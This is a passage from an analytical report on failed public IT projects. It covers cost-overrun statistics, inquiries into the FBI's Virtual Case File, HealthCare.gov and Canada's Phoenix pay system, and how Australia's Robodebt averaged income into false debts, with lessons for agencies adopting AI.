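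US evidence suggests that agencies tend to understate the risks of their own IT projects. GAO's *IT Dashboard*, published in October 2026, assessed 53 federal IT investments from their risk documents and compared the results with the ratings from agencies' chief information officers. It found more risk than the agency did in 24 cases and less in only two. Agencies had also failed to update 21 of the ratings on time.

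GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers 24 IT programmes that the Department of Defense uses for business functions such as logistics and personnel. Since January 2023, 12 had reported cost increases, with a median of $173.5 million, and seven had reported delays, with a median of 15 months. The share with cost increases is close to McKinsey's, but the share with delays is much lower, perhaps partly because GAO counted changes over about two years while McKinsey looked at finished projects.

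Australia's figures are more encouraging. The Australian Government's *Major Digital Projects Report 2026* (2026) covers 103 projects worth A$9.7 billion and finds that most of the larger ones are on track. Projects with low or medium-low confidence ratings fell from 25.0% to 6.5% of the larger projects' total budget. The government attributes the remaining low ratings mainly to tight schedules, along with shortages of staff and skills.

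### Objections to the datasets

The projects in the data may not be representative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms to take part, and only 29 agreed. They argue that firms willing to share their records probably manage projects better than average, so actual results are likely to be worse than the data show. This argument is reasonable for the firms, and is not needed for the federal projects, since agencies had to file budget forms for them. The argument is less convincing for the 2012 study, which drew partly on audit reports. Auditors often investigate programmes because they are in trouble, which would make overruns look more common than they are.

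The 2022 dataset also leaves out projects that were cancelled before they finished. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including them would make the results worse. But the dataset therefore also excludes any case where staging worked as intended and an agency stopped a bad project at an early stage gate.

The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured against. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used the estimate in the final business case. Agencies that revise their targets can look much better. GAO found that 18 of 19 major programmes at the Department of Homeland Security were meeting their most recent targets, but that the department's portfolio, which includes ships as well as IT, was due to cost over $11 billion more than initially planned.

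A project may also stay within budget because the agency delivered less. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that half of public IT projects had their budgets cut over the previous four years, by an average of 75%. A project that loses most of its money and drops most of its features may cost well below its original estimate. The finding that the typical project had no overrun is therefore weaker evidence of success than it seems.

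Researchers also disagree about what counts as failure. The Standish Group's widely quoted *Chaos Report* sorts projects into "successful", "challenged" and "failed". Budzier and Flyvbjerg note that academics have criticised its opaque data collection, and cite research finding that using its definitions can harm an organisation. If projects are judged by whether they meet their estimates, managers have a reason to inflate those estimates.

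McKinsey claims that only one project in 200 meets its budget, schedule and expected benefits, but its percentages for budget and schedule probably come from different subsets of the data. It reports that 59% of projects finished within budget, 47% finished on time and one in 14, or about 7%, did both. If these figures described the same projects, 59 + 47 − 7 = 99% would have met at least one of the two targets, and only 1% would have been both late and over budget, which is hard to believe. McKinsey also says that virtually none of the public projects had their benefits measured after completion, so the one-in-200 figure is very weak evidence about whether public systems were useful.

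Estimates also vary considerably between analyses. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* put the average overrun of large projects at 45%, while the later analysis gives 75% for projects of all sizes. Another McKinsey article reports that public projects are six times as likely as private ones to go over budget, but in the later figures they are only about one and a half times as likely. The same article says each extra year of planned duration adds 15% to cost overruns. Budzier and Flyvbjerg put the increase at 4.2 percentage points, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in overruns between short, medium and long projects. Fat tails explain some of this variation, since a few extreme projects can shift an average.

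### Smaller projects, stopping rules and harm

If overruns spread through connections, projects with fewer connections should have thinner tails. That is a reason to divide a large programme into parts that can work separately. But a smaller budget does not guarantee fewer connections. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues divided their projects into three groups by budget, the tails were about equally fat in each. The largest overrun relative to budget was on a job to customise workflow software, which cost $425,000 instead of the expected $1,500. Starting small does limit how much money an agency can lose, since even that overrun was smaller in dollars than a 1% overrun on a $100 million programme.

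The fat tail of cost overruns is also a reason to stop projects that go badly wrong. Suppose an agency splits a $100 million programme into ten $10 million projects, each with the same odds of overrunning as the projects in the dataset. At an average of 1.8 times the budget, the expected total is $180 million, the same as without the split. Under the power law, the 10.6% of projects that reach twice their budget go on to cost an average of 8.7 times their budget. If the agency stops them at that point, it saves 0.106 × (8.7 − 2) × $100 million, or about $71 million, and the expected total falls to about $109 million.

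The agency would still have to do without the parts it had stopped, or pay for replacements. Applying the same rule to the undivided programme would save as much on average, but the agency would risk losing the whole system at once, which makes the decision to stop much harder. McKinsey's analysis suggests that many public bodies lack explicit criteria for when to stop funding a project that is over budget. An agency without such criteria may gain little from splitting its work into stages.

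The data show little sign that experience alone reduces overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of overruns over the 13 years they studied, and no significant difference in the tail of the distribution between organisations with several projects in the dataset and those with only one. This is weak evidence against learning, because organisations may have taken on harder projects as they improved, and one with a single project in the dataset may have completed many others. The dataset does not show whether an organisation had worked up from easier projects to harder ones.

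None of these datasets records harm to the public or sorts projects by the seriousness of the decisions they support. Flyvbjerg and colleagues group projects by type, such as supply chain or human resources, but a human resources system might book holidays or help decide whom to dismiss. Cost is a poor guide to either harm or seriousness. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from people on benefits, was a small IT project that did enormous harm. A cheap AI model that was built on time and within budget but mistakenly cut off thousands of people's benefits would count as a success in all of these statistics.

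## Inquiries into failed projects: contracts, integration, expertise and warnings

Cost and schedule data show how often public IT projects go wrong, while official inquiries can show how a single project went wrong, from its first contract to its collapse. Three such inquiries examined Virtual Case File, a case management system that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) abandoned in 2005; HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website that broke down on its first day in 2013; and Phoenix, a payroll system that began paying Canada's federal employees the wrong amounts in 2016. Poor contracts, weak integration, lost expertise and ignored warnings contributed to all three failures, though not always in the form that audits of public IT usually describe.

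### Virtual Case File and Sentinel

In mid-2001 the FBI started Trilogy, a programme to modernise its computers, its network and its main investigative software. The Department of Justice considered Trilogy too large for one contractor and made the FBI use two. DynCorp was to supply the computers and network, and Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) the software. At first, SAIC was to give the bureau's old case system a web interface. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI decided this would not meet its needs and asked for an entirely new system, Virtual Case File.

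The FBI tried to shorten the schedule while it was enlarging the task. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005) reports that an extra $78 million did little to speed Trilogy up. The computers and network were ready in April 2004, just ahead of the original target of May. SAIC delivered a first version of Virtual Case File in December 2003, on the accelerated schedule, but the FBI rejected it because it was not a working system and did not meet the requirements. In January 2005 an FBI official said that SAIC had completed only a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). By then the bureau expected to spend $170 million on the software, up from $119 million in the original plan.

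The inspector general blamed poorly defined and slowly evolving requirements, weak contracting and a lack of continuity in management, among other faults. On contracting, the inspector general recommended that the FBI freeze its critical requirements before signing another contract, and include defined requirements, progress milestones and penalties in future ones. Integration seems to have been an afterthought, since the original budget had no separate money for an integrator and the later one had $5.5 million, about 1% of the total. The FBI had also failed to deal adequately with problems raised in earlier reports on Trilogy. It responded that the inspector general's findings were consistent with its own internal reviews.

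Before abandoning the project, the FBI planned a six-week trial of a reduced version of the new system in one field office and one smaller office. Staff could use it to approve documents electronically and load them into the old system, but not to manage cases. A successful trial would have shown that the approval step worked, but it would not have tested case management, which was the harder part.

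The FBI ended the project in March 2005 and announced a replacement called Sentinel, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Pre-Acquisition Planning for and Controls Over the Sentinel Case Management System* (2006). The inspector general had expected little of the earlier work to carry over, because technology had advanced and the FBI now wanted to adapt commercial products. Agents meanwhile had to keep using the old system and paper files, which made it hard to search for and share evidence, but the FBI never made them depend on a new system that did not work.

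Sentinel also began as a contractor's project. The FBI hired Lockheed Martin in 2006 to build it in phases, but the project ran late and over budget. In 2010 the bureau took over the work with a much smaller team that wrote and tested the software in short cycles. Staff across the FBI began using Sentinel in 2012. An in-house team can drop or reorder features without renegotiating a contract, which probably helped. But the team also inherited the parts that Lockheed Martin had finished, and by then the FBI had spent almost a decade working out what it needed. Sentinel's recovery fits the view that agencies need their own experts, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from bringing the work in-house.

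### HealthCare.gov before the launch

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided for websites where people could compare private health insurance plans, apply for help with the cost and enrol. States could run their own, and the federal government would run HealthCare.gov for the rest. In July 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) opened Plan Finder, an early version of the site that only gave information about plans. A small team had built it in three months for about $17 million. It ran smoothly and had about 2 million visitors in its first year.

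Building Plan Finder first was the closest any of the three projects came to starting with a low-risk use, and it does not seem to have helped. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) reports that staff thought the ease of building Plan Finder may have led them to underestimate how hard the full site would be. That would be an example of the overconfidence Levinthal and March describe, although staff gave this explanation after the failure, when they were looking for reasons. Skills also had little chance to transfer, because the Plan Finder team came from HHS and the White House, while the full project moved in 2011 to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs the largest public health insurance programmes.

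CMS had more relevant experience of its own. In 2006 it had launched Medicare's prescription drug benefit, which also relied on private insurers. It had coordinated the contractors itself and fixed problems after the launch. HealthCare.gov was larger and more complex, but CMS staff tended to rely on their experience of the earlier project. One technical official regarded the launch as a test and expected repairs to follow, as they had for the drug benefit. The theory of absorptive capacity favours such closely related experience, but here CMS seems to have learned a habit from it that was safe only on a smaller project.

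The contracts gave CMS little control over cost or quality. CMS awarded 55 of the project's 60 contracts under existing agreements, which was quick but limited competition. Only 16 companies could bid to build the core of the site. Four did, and CMS found only one proposal, from CGI Federal, technically acceptable. The contract described the work in very broad terms and paid CGI Federal its costs plus a fixed fee, so CMS had to pay for correcting defects as well as for the original work. The contract's value rose from $58 million to $207 million.

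CMS also kept changing what it wanted. Some of this was hard to avoid, because nobody knew how many states would use the federal site. In 2010 some officials expected as few as eight, but 36 eventually did. CGI Federal planned to cope by building the software in two-week cycles, so that work could start on some parts before CMS had settled the others. But CMS often changed the requirements in the middle of a cycle, and the board that was supposed to approve changes frequently cancelled its meetings. In 2012, CMS staff with no authority to alter the contract added numerous items to it without the knowledge of the officials responsible for it. Working in short cycles requires someone who can make decisions quickly, and CMS had no such person. When the inspector general's staff asked who had led the project, people named four different divisions, and some named posts that had been vacant.

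The site had no clear systems integrator either. CMS believed it was doing the job itself, although few of its staff had experience of integrating anything so large. The login system shows the risk. QSSI, which built it, planned its capacity on the assumption that people could look at plans without creating an account. But the browsing tool QSSI had in mind would have required an account, and CMS postponed it shortly before the launch anyway. Every visitor therefore had to go through a login system that was too small.

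Both CMS and its contractor CGI Federal were short of expertise. Between 2011 and 2015, 30 of the 45 director and deputy director posts in the CMS office responsible for marketplace policy were vacant at some point, and seven people in turn held one of them. In January 2012 CMS told CGI Federal to use an unusual type of database, despite the company's warning that it had little experience with that type, and CGI Federal never employed enough specialists. QSSI used the same product for the hub that checked applicants' details with other agencies, hired enough people who knew it, and did not report the same problems. The two companies had the same client and deadline, so the comparison suggests that the shortage of specialists mattered more than the choice of product, although the hub was a different job and may have been easier.

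### Eighteen warnings, one launch and a repair

CMS received 18 detailed, documented warnings about HealthCare.gov between July 2011 and July 2013, but they often reached only some of the people who needed them. One firm's 11 technical reports went to technical staff. McKinsey's recommendations went to senior officials, and the project's chief technical official did not know about them. The most common advice was to put one person or body in charge and to stop revising policy. In early 2013 CMS chose its chief operating officer to lead the project, but it did not formally announce the appointment or relieve the officer of that full-time job.

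CMS got a clearer warning in the summer. It had asked CGI Federal for a fairly simple tool to let people create accounts before enrolment opened. A week after the tool should have gone live, staff found 105 defects in it. The defects caused alarm, and in August CMS raised the number of its technical staff on the project from 51 to 111 and cut features from the site. But its leaders never formally discussed moving the launch date of October 1. Some staff thought the law required that date, but it required only that insurance begin by January 1, 2014. Others feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law.

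The project even had a formal stage gate, since federal rules required a senior official to accept the security risks before any part of the site could operate. A week before the launch, the agency's chief information security officer objected that testing of the core system was incomplete. CMS responded by passing the decision up to its administrator, who was also responsible for opening the site on time. The administrator signed a six-month authorisation on condition that staff finish the testing later.

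On the first day, 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, five times as many as CMS had expected. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan. Inefficient software also contributed to the failure, in some cases querying its database more than 100 times for an operation that should have taken one or two queries. CMS had never tested the system from end to end, because the parts arrived too late.

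CMS repaired the site quickly, correcting the existing software instead of starting again. Many of the same people did the work, joined by engineers from leading technology firms. CMS also moved the separate operations centres into one, made QSSI the systems integrator and bought tools to monitor the whole site. One of the new engineers recalled that, until then, they had often learned about outages from CNN. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and over 90% by the end of the month. By the end of March, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. The site improved so much with much the same code and staff that the way CMS had organised the project seems to have been a large part of the problem. But the repair also had White House attention and the help of some of the best engineers in the country, which few agencies can count on.

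The site also had faults that were harder to notice than outages and took longer to fix. In February 2014 it could not resolve about 2.6 million of 2.9 million cases in which an applicant's details did not match government records, because CMS had not yet built the software to do so. The inspector general also found that the site's controls did not always ensure correct eligibility decisions. These faults are a closer parallel than the crash for AI that helps decide claims.

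### Phoenix

In 2009 Canada's government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that administers federal pay, hired IBM in 2011 to adapt commercial software to the government's rules. The department also moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and replaced about 1,200 posts with 550. The government expected to save C$70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer pay advisers.

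Many of the faults described in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) go back to a decision in 2012. After the planning phase, IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce. The Treasury Board, the ministers who control spending, had approved C$155 million three years earlier. The department did not consider asking for more, and the three executives in charge worked with IBM to make the project fit the budget. They removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, dropped some tests, assigned fewer people and cut the gap between the two launch waves from seven months to two. One missing function was retroactive pay, which is owed, for example, to people who have stood in for their boss. The executives planned to add such functions after every department had moved to Phoenix. They did not check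 whether the expected savings still made sense.

The auditors examined 111 of the 984 functions that the department had said pay advisers would need at launch. Thirty were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed testing and nobody had retested them. The department never tested Phoenix as a whole. It had planned a pilot in one department, where the old system would keep paying people so that errors would not affect anyone's wages. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects, the kind of problem the pilot would have revealed, and they could not reschedule it without delaying the launch.

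Before Phoenix, the department had moved 92,000 employees' files to the pay centre in Miramichi, assuming that each of its 460 advisers could handle 200. By July 2015 it knew that they were managing about 150 each, or 69,000 in total. Many experienced advisers had not moved to Miramichi, and their replacements were still learning. The department still went ahead with plans to give the centre another 92,000 files, for a total of 400 per adviser, because it expected Phoenix to make them more productive. They would have had to work at nearly three times their current rate, using unfamiliar software with functions missing.

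Fourteen departments and agencies told Public Services and Procurement Canada in January 2016 that they had significant concerns about the Phoenix pay system. Gartner, a consulting firm hired by the Treasury Board's staff, reported on 11 February that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler pay, and running the old system in parallel. The Phoenix executives did not consider the report before the launch on 24 February.

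A week before the launch, the executives told the department's deputy minister, its most senior official, that everything was ready, leaving out the serious problems they knew about. The executives or people who reported to them chaired almost every committee that oversaw the project, so the deputy minister had no independent source of information. Internal auditors planned four audits of Phoenix but carried out none. An outside firm reviewed the system's readiness, but the executives approved its questions and the list of people it interviewed, all of whom worked on the project. The auditor general called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

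### Why the two waves gave no chance to stop

Phoenix had a kind of staged roll-out, going live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. In principle, the government could have called off the second wave after seeing how the first went.

The 57 days between the waves allowed for about four paydays, which is very little time to find faults in a payroll system. A system may pay someone correctly until they are promoted, take leave or fill in for a colleague, and the resulting request may wait in a queue for weeks. The auditors later calculated that about 30% of employees had errors in the pay issued on 6 April, two weeks before the second wave. A year later the figure was 51%, so the early results, though already alarming, understated how bad the problems would become. Managers may not have had the 30% figure before the second wave, but even with it,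 two weeks was too short to find the causes and fix them.

To stop, the department would also have needed another way to pay staff. It completed its contingency plan less than two weeks before the first wave, and in all but one of the plan's scenarios Phoenix kept running while staff dealt with the problem. Officials had told other departments that there were too few pay advisers and too little money to keep the old system going if Phoenix was late. The government had cut the advisers' posts because it expected Phoenix to save money, and the shortage of advisers then became an argument for going ahead. An agency that dismisses caseworkers because it expects AI to replace them could put itself in the same position.

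Finally, nobody independent could decide whether to halt the second wave. That decision fell to the same executives who had pressed on with the first, and the auditors found no document recording a decision to proceed. Keeping the original gap of seven months would have produced more evidence, but without a way to go back or an independent decision-maker, the government might just have watched the problems build up for longer.

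Gartner's proposal would have been safer, mostly because running both systems for the same employees and comparing the results would have exposed errors before anyone was paid incorrectly. Starting with simple departments would also have limited the number of people affected, though it would have revealed little about how Phoenix handled complicated pay.

### The replacement for Phoenix

Canada is now replacing Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) gives a preliminary cost estimate of more than C$4.2 billion, excluding departments' own spending on the move. The budget for Phoenix and the pay centre was C$310 million, although Dayforce will also replace 30 personnel systems.

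One of the main lessons the government drew from Phoenix was to simplify its pay rules before changing the software again. It reached an agreement with unions on retroactive pay in 2018. In 2022 officials identified several more areas to simplify, including temporary promotions and payouts of unused leave, but by September 2025 they had raised only one of these with the unions and reached agreement on none. The department is therefore having Dayforce customised to handle the existing rules, at a cost of almost C$4 million a year. Customisation could also make it harder to leave the supplier, which has a ten-year contract worth almost C$351 million that the government can extend to 20 years, according to GPA's *Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation* (2025).

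Another risk is that old, uncleared errors will pass into Dayforce. In September 2025 the pay centre had a backlog of more than 233,000 transactions affecting over 133,000 employees, and two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old. The department is concentrating on the organisations that will move first. In six months it reduced the backlog by 61% at one of them and by 44% at another, compared with 21% elsewhere. Prioritising these organisations makes sense with limited staff, but it will also make the first wave a weaker test for the later ones.

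The pay centre's measure of delay could also cause problems at a stage gate. The centre counts only the time its advisers spend working on a request, not the time spent waiting for other departments to send or correct documents. A request that takes two days of work and three months of waiting is recorded as two days, although the employee has waited more than three months. Officials who rely on this figure when deciding whether to move to the next wave could be far too optimistic.

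The plan is nonetheless much better than the one for Phoenix. Three organisations are due to move first, in 2027, and one of them is the department that runs the payroll, so its own staff will notice if their pay is wrong. Phoenix will keep running for everyone who has not yet moved, so the government can postpone a later wave. However, this is not the parallel running Gartner wanted, because each employee will be on only one system.

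In January 2026, however, the department cut three years from the schedule and now aims to finish by March 2031, partly to reduce the cost and complexity of running two systems at once. Running both also allows the department to stop the changeover, so the saving comes partly at the expense of safety. Hogan (2026), in *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada*, told a parliamentary committee that the two organisations in charge still had time to deal with these risks. The audit reached a favourable overall conclusion but did not cover procurement, development or testing, where much of the trouble with Phoenix began.

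### Causes the projects shared, and who could have stopped them

| | Virtual Case File | HealthCare.gov | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | New requirements after signing, with weak controls | Broadly defined work, paid at cost plus a fee | A budget set three years before the full estimate |
| Integration | Two contractors and too little coordination | No clear integrator until after the launch | An integrator, but mismatched data from departments |
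| Expertise | Frequent changes of management | Vacant posts and little experience of integration on this scale | Loss of experienced pay advisers |
| Warnings | Earlier reports on Trilogy | 18 documented warnings | 14 departments, Gartner and the pay centre's own results |
| Who could stop it | The FBI, which rejected the first version | The head of CMS, under pressure from above | In practice, the three executives |

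In the Phoenix, FBI and CMS projects, the agency committed itself before it knew what it needed. Phoenix fits auditors' frequent description of bad procurement as too rigid, because an old budget determined what the system could do. The FBI and CMS contracts were, if anything, too loose, and officials could keep changing their minds at public expense. A stricter contract would not have solved the underlying problem at CMS in 2011, because the policy was still unsettled.

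The table also shows that appointing an integrator is not enough. IBM had that role on Phoenix, but it could not make personnel records in 101 departments and agencies match the new system. Expertise also includes knowledge of the work itself, as well as technical skill. Canada lost people who understood pay, and the department made little use of those who remained elsewhere. For agencies adopting AI, losing the caseworkers who can tell when an answer is wrong may be a greater risk than failing to recruit data scientists, which agencies often worry about.

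Officials knew of serious problems beforehand in all three cases. The evidence is strongest for HealthCare.gov and Phoenix, where dated documents show who received which warning. More warnings would probably have made little difference, because people at CMS heard bad news so often that it stopped alarming them, and in Canada the three executives did not pass the warnings on.

Of the three, only the FBI refused to accept a system. It had a clear occasion to refuse, because SAIC had to deliver a working product and the FBI could see that it had not. The FBI's old system also still ran, though badly. CMS had a public White House promise to meet and no earlier system that could enrol people, while Canada had already cut the number of staff who ran its old payroll. An agency's power to stop a project depends on who is in charge and on whether the agency can continue its work without the new system.

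### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Inquiries like these work backwards from a known failure, which makes the warnings that came true stand out. One CMS official recalled that people felt at the time that "it is always like this on major projects". That view had some basis, since the website for the Medicare drug benefit had opened about three weeks late and the programme recovered from its early problems. None of the three inquiries counted how many warnings similar projects received before launching successfully, so 18 warnings could be unusual or fairly normal.

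Investigators can limit hindsight bias by relying on records made before anyone knew the outcome. The Canadian auditors read the emails of ten executives, and the HHS Office of Inspector General searched about 2.5 million documents and interviewed 86 people. Interviews are more prone to this bias because people who have lived through a disaster tend to remember it as more predictable than it was. Hindsight can also affect which documents investigators choose to quote.

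We can't tell how much vacant posts and confused leadership explain HealthCare.gov's failure without knowing how common they are in well-run projects. But we don't need a comparison to see that 460 pay advisers who handle 150 files each can handle only 69,000 files, far fewer than 184,000. A measured result that contradicts the plan is strong evidence by itself. Agencies could look for such results before a launch instead of trying to judge how worried their reviewers sound.

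Comparing parts of the same project can also help explain a failure. The FBI's two Trilogy contracts had much the same management and oversight. The computers and network arrived roughly on the original schedule, about 41% over budget, but the software never worked, so poor oversight alone cannot explain the difference. The change in requirements is a more likely cause because it affected the software most, though installing computers is also easier than redesigning how agents handle cases.

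The inspector general's review of HealthCare.gov did not cover an obvious comparison, the fifteen states that were running their own insurance websites under the same law at the same time. Some CMS staff argued that the task was so hard that any agency would have struggled. The inspector general agreed that the risk of failure was high but still blamed management for many of the problems. A study of which state sites worked, and how their managers had organised them, could help settle the disagreement.

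The 2026 audit of Dayforce is unusual because the auditors wrote it before the system had paid anyone. They identified specific risks, and the next few years will show whether those risks mattered. If Dayforce pays people correctly despite complicated rules, a large backlog and a shorter schedule, those three faults will seem less important than they do now. If it fails, the auditors will have been right to worry, but it will still be hard to tell which fault caused the failure.

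## Systems whose output was trusted when it was wrong

Canadian public servants could see Phoenix's pay errors in their bank accounts. Other systems have done harm because officials acted on wrong output as if it were right, and left the people affected to prove otherwise. Three well-known cases are Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits; the Dutch childcare benefits scandal; and Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's Post Office. In each, software helped determine who owed money or came under suspicion of fraud, so these cases are closer precedents for AI in decisions about people than a website crash is.

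### How Robodebt invented income

Australia sets benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services compared the income that recipients declared with the annual pay their employers reported to the tax office, and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year its staff picked about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. For each one, they read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

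Under Robodebt, the department treated the mismatch itself as evidence of a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this happened, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its overview. The department wrote to people whose records did not match and told them to go online and explain. If someone did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. If the average exceeded the income a person could have without losing benefit, the department assumed it had overpaid them.

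Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. They correctly declare an income of zero. Their employer reports annual pay of 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, and averaging gives:

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The software has therefore added A$13,000 (13 × A$1,000) of false income to the benefit period. It has also removed A$13,000 from the fortnights of work, but that doesn't help the person, who wasn't claiming benefits then.

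The resulting debt is smaller than A$13,000 because benefits fall gradually as income rises. A simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight might fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would then reduce it by 0.5 × 900 = A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the department would claim to have overpaid 13 × 450 = A$5,850. With the 10% penalty that Robodebt could add, someone who had declared everything correctly would be billed A$6,435.

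If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, averaging would have produced the right answer in this example. But employers had to report only the financial year. Even exact dates would not have been enough for people whose hours changed from one fortnight to the next. An expert who reported to the commission explained on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

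The department had evidence of the problem before Robodebt started. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). An averaged debt was therefore very unlikely to be exactly right, though the percentage does not show how large the differences were or whom they favoured.

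### Taking people out of the process, and putting them back

Robodebt moved the work of checking from officials to the people who received the letters. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It also sent letters to old addresses, and averaged the income of people who never saw them.

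Replying could be just as risky, because many people logged on and confirmed the correct annual figure, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people in the online scheme, or 76%, had debts based on averaging.

The public argument about accuracy used a figure that did not measure how often the system was right. The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, but some of the debts in that 80% were false. An agency would have the same problem if it measured an AI model's accuracy by how many of its fraud flags end in a penalty, when the penalty follows more or less automatically from the flag.

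In February 2017 the department relaunched the scheme under a new name and required a manual step before the software could average anyone's income. It also suspended averaging for some reviews until August, but averaging remained a basis for debts until November 2019. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews under the first online version and 928,751 under the two that followed, so about 81% of these reviews took place after the early public outcry.

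Putting a person back into the process helped little because that person applied the same rule to the same annual figure. The earlier manual version of Robodebt, which ran from July 2015, had the same fault. Human reviewers can catch this kind of error only if they have other evidence, such as payslips, and permission to drop the debt if that evidence is missing.

### What the pilots showed

The department rolled out Robodebt in stages. In May and June 2015 it tried the process on 1,000 people and then on another 1,600, with staff doing by hand what the software would later do. The manual version followed in July. A limited online release began in July 2016, and its last part involved about 1,000 people. In September the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year.

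About 60% of the 2,600 people in the 2015 pilots did not respond, far more than the scheme's budget had assumed. In a group that size, chance alone would probably move the figure by only about two percentage points. If the pilots were typical, about 12,000 of each week's 20,000 letters would go unanswered, and most of the recipients who didn't answer could expect an averaged debt. Officials could have done this calculation more than a year before the full launch.

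They drafted a briefing on the pilots for the secretary, the department's most senior official, but according to a November 2015 email it was "not progressing". The commission could not establish whether the secretary learned the results some other way. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots or the manual version before the full launch.

The online system also had faults unrelated to averaging. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it did not match two versions of an employer's name. The department had not tested the screens on members of the public, and planned to do so in 2017. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a manager who had helped develop the scheme later testified that it was not ready. The manager described resisting pressure to launch until September 2016, then going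 on leave and learning that the system had gone live anyway. Having been so closely involved, the manager had good reason to avoid blame, but the Royal Commission also found that many problems remained at the launch.

The pilots therefore produced a clear warning at small scale, but the decision to expand the scheme did not depend on it. Before the pilots had finished, the government had announced the scheme in the May 2015 budget as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Stopping would have left a shortfall in the budget. Canada's government had put itself in much the same position by counting on savings from Phoenix before the system worked.

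No pilot could have found everything that was wrong with Robodebt. Running more cases could not show whether the law allowed the department to treat averaged income as proof of a debt.

### The legal advice and the outside checks

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had already advised the department that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that one of the department's policy managers called the proposal "flawed" in an email that November because the law required a fortnightly assessment. In February 2015, a briefing to ministers still stated that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the version for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that no legislation was necessary and that the way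 officials assessed income would not change.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the other department during preparation of the cabinet proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It found that the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

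Much of what the department knew was in its own instructions to staff. In June 2016, officials circulated an extract warning that averaging income over 12 months would give a wrong result for someone who had worked for only part of the year. The extract allowed staff to use an annual figure if they had tried every possible way to find the actual income. Some officials may have thought that a letter inviting people to correct the figure met this condition.

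When the first public complaints came, over the Christmas holidays of 2016, the secretary, the chief lawyer and the most senior specialist in benefits law were all on leave. The acting secretary, whose background was in property and procurement, asked for legal advice even though colleagues said the department had used the approach for about 30 years. The department had never obtained legal advice on averaging as Robodebt used it. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that the secretary had stopped work on the request. The secretary was one of the four people in whose conduct the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corruption.

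The Ombudsman's investigation might have ended the scheme in 2017. Instead, officials supplied a new legal opinion, citing no statute or court case, that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available to it, and ministers cited the report against their critics for the next two years.

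People could also appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept relying on averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with similar debts could not learn from them.

One case shows how a general fault can survive individual appeals. A tribunal member upheld a debt of A$2,495, calculated by averaging, as reasonable because there was no information about the person's actual earnings. When the person appealed to the next level, the department's lawyers advised waiving the whole debt. They noted that defending it would cost far more than A$2,495 and that the hearing might raise the issue of averaging. Each such waiver was sensible and cheap, but if the department always settled, it would never get a ruling on averaging itself.

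Two Federal Court cases forced the government to confront the problem. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. These sums do not measure the distress people suffered. By July 2017, the responsible minister knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families had named the scheme as a factor.

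### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

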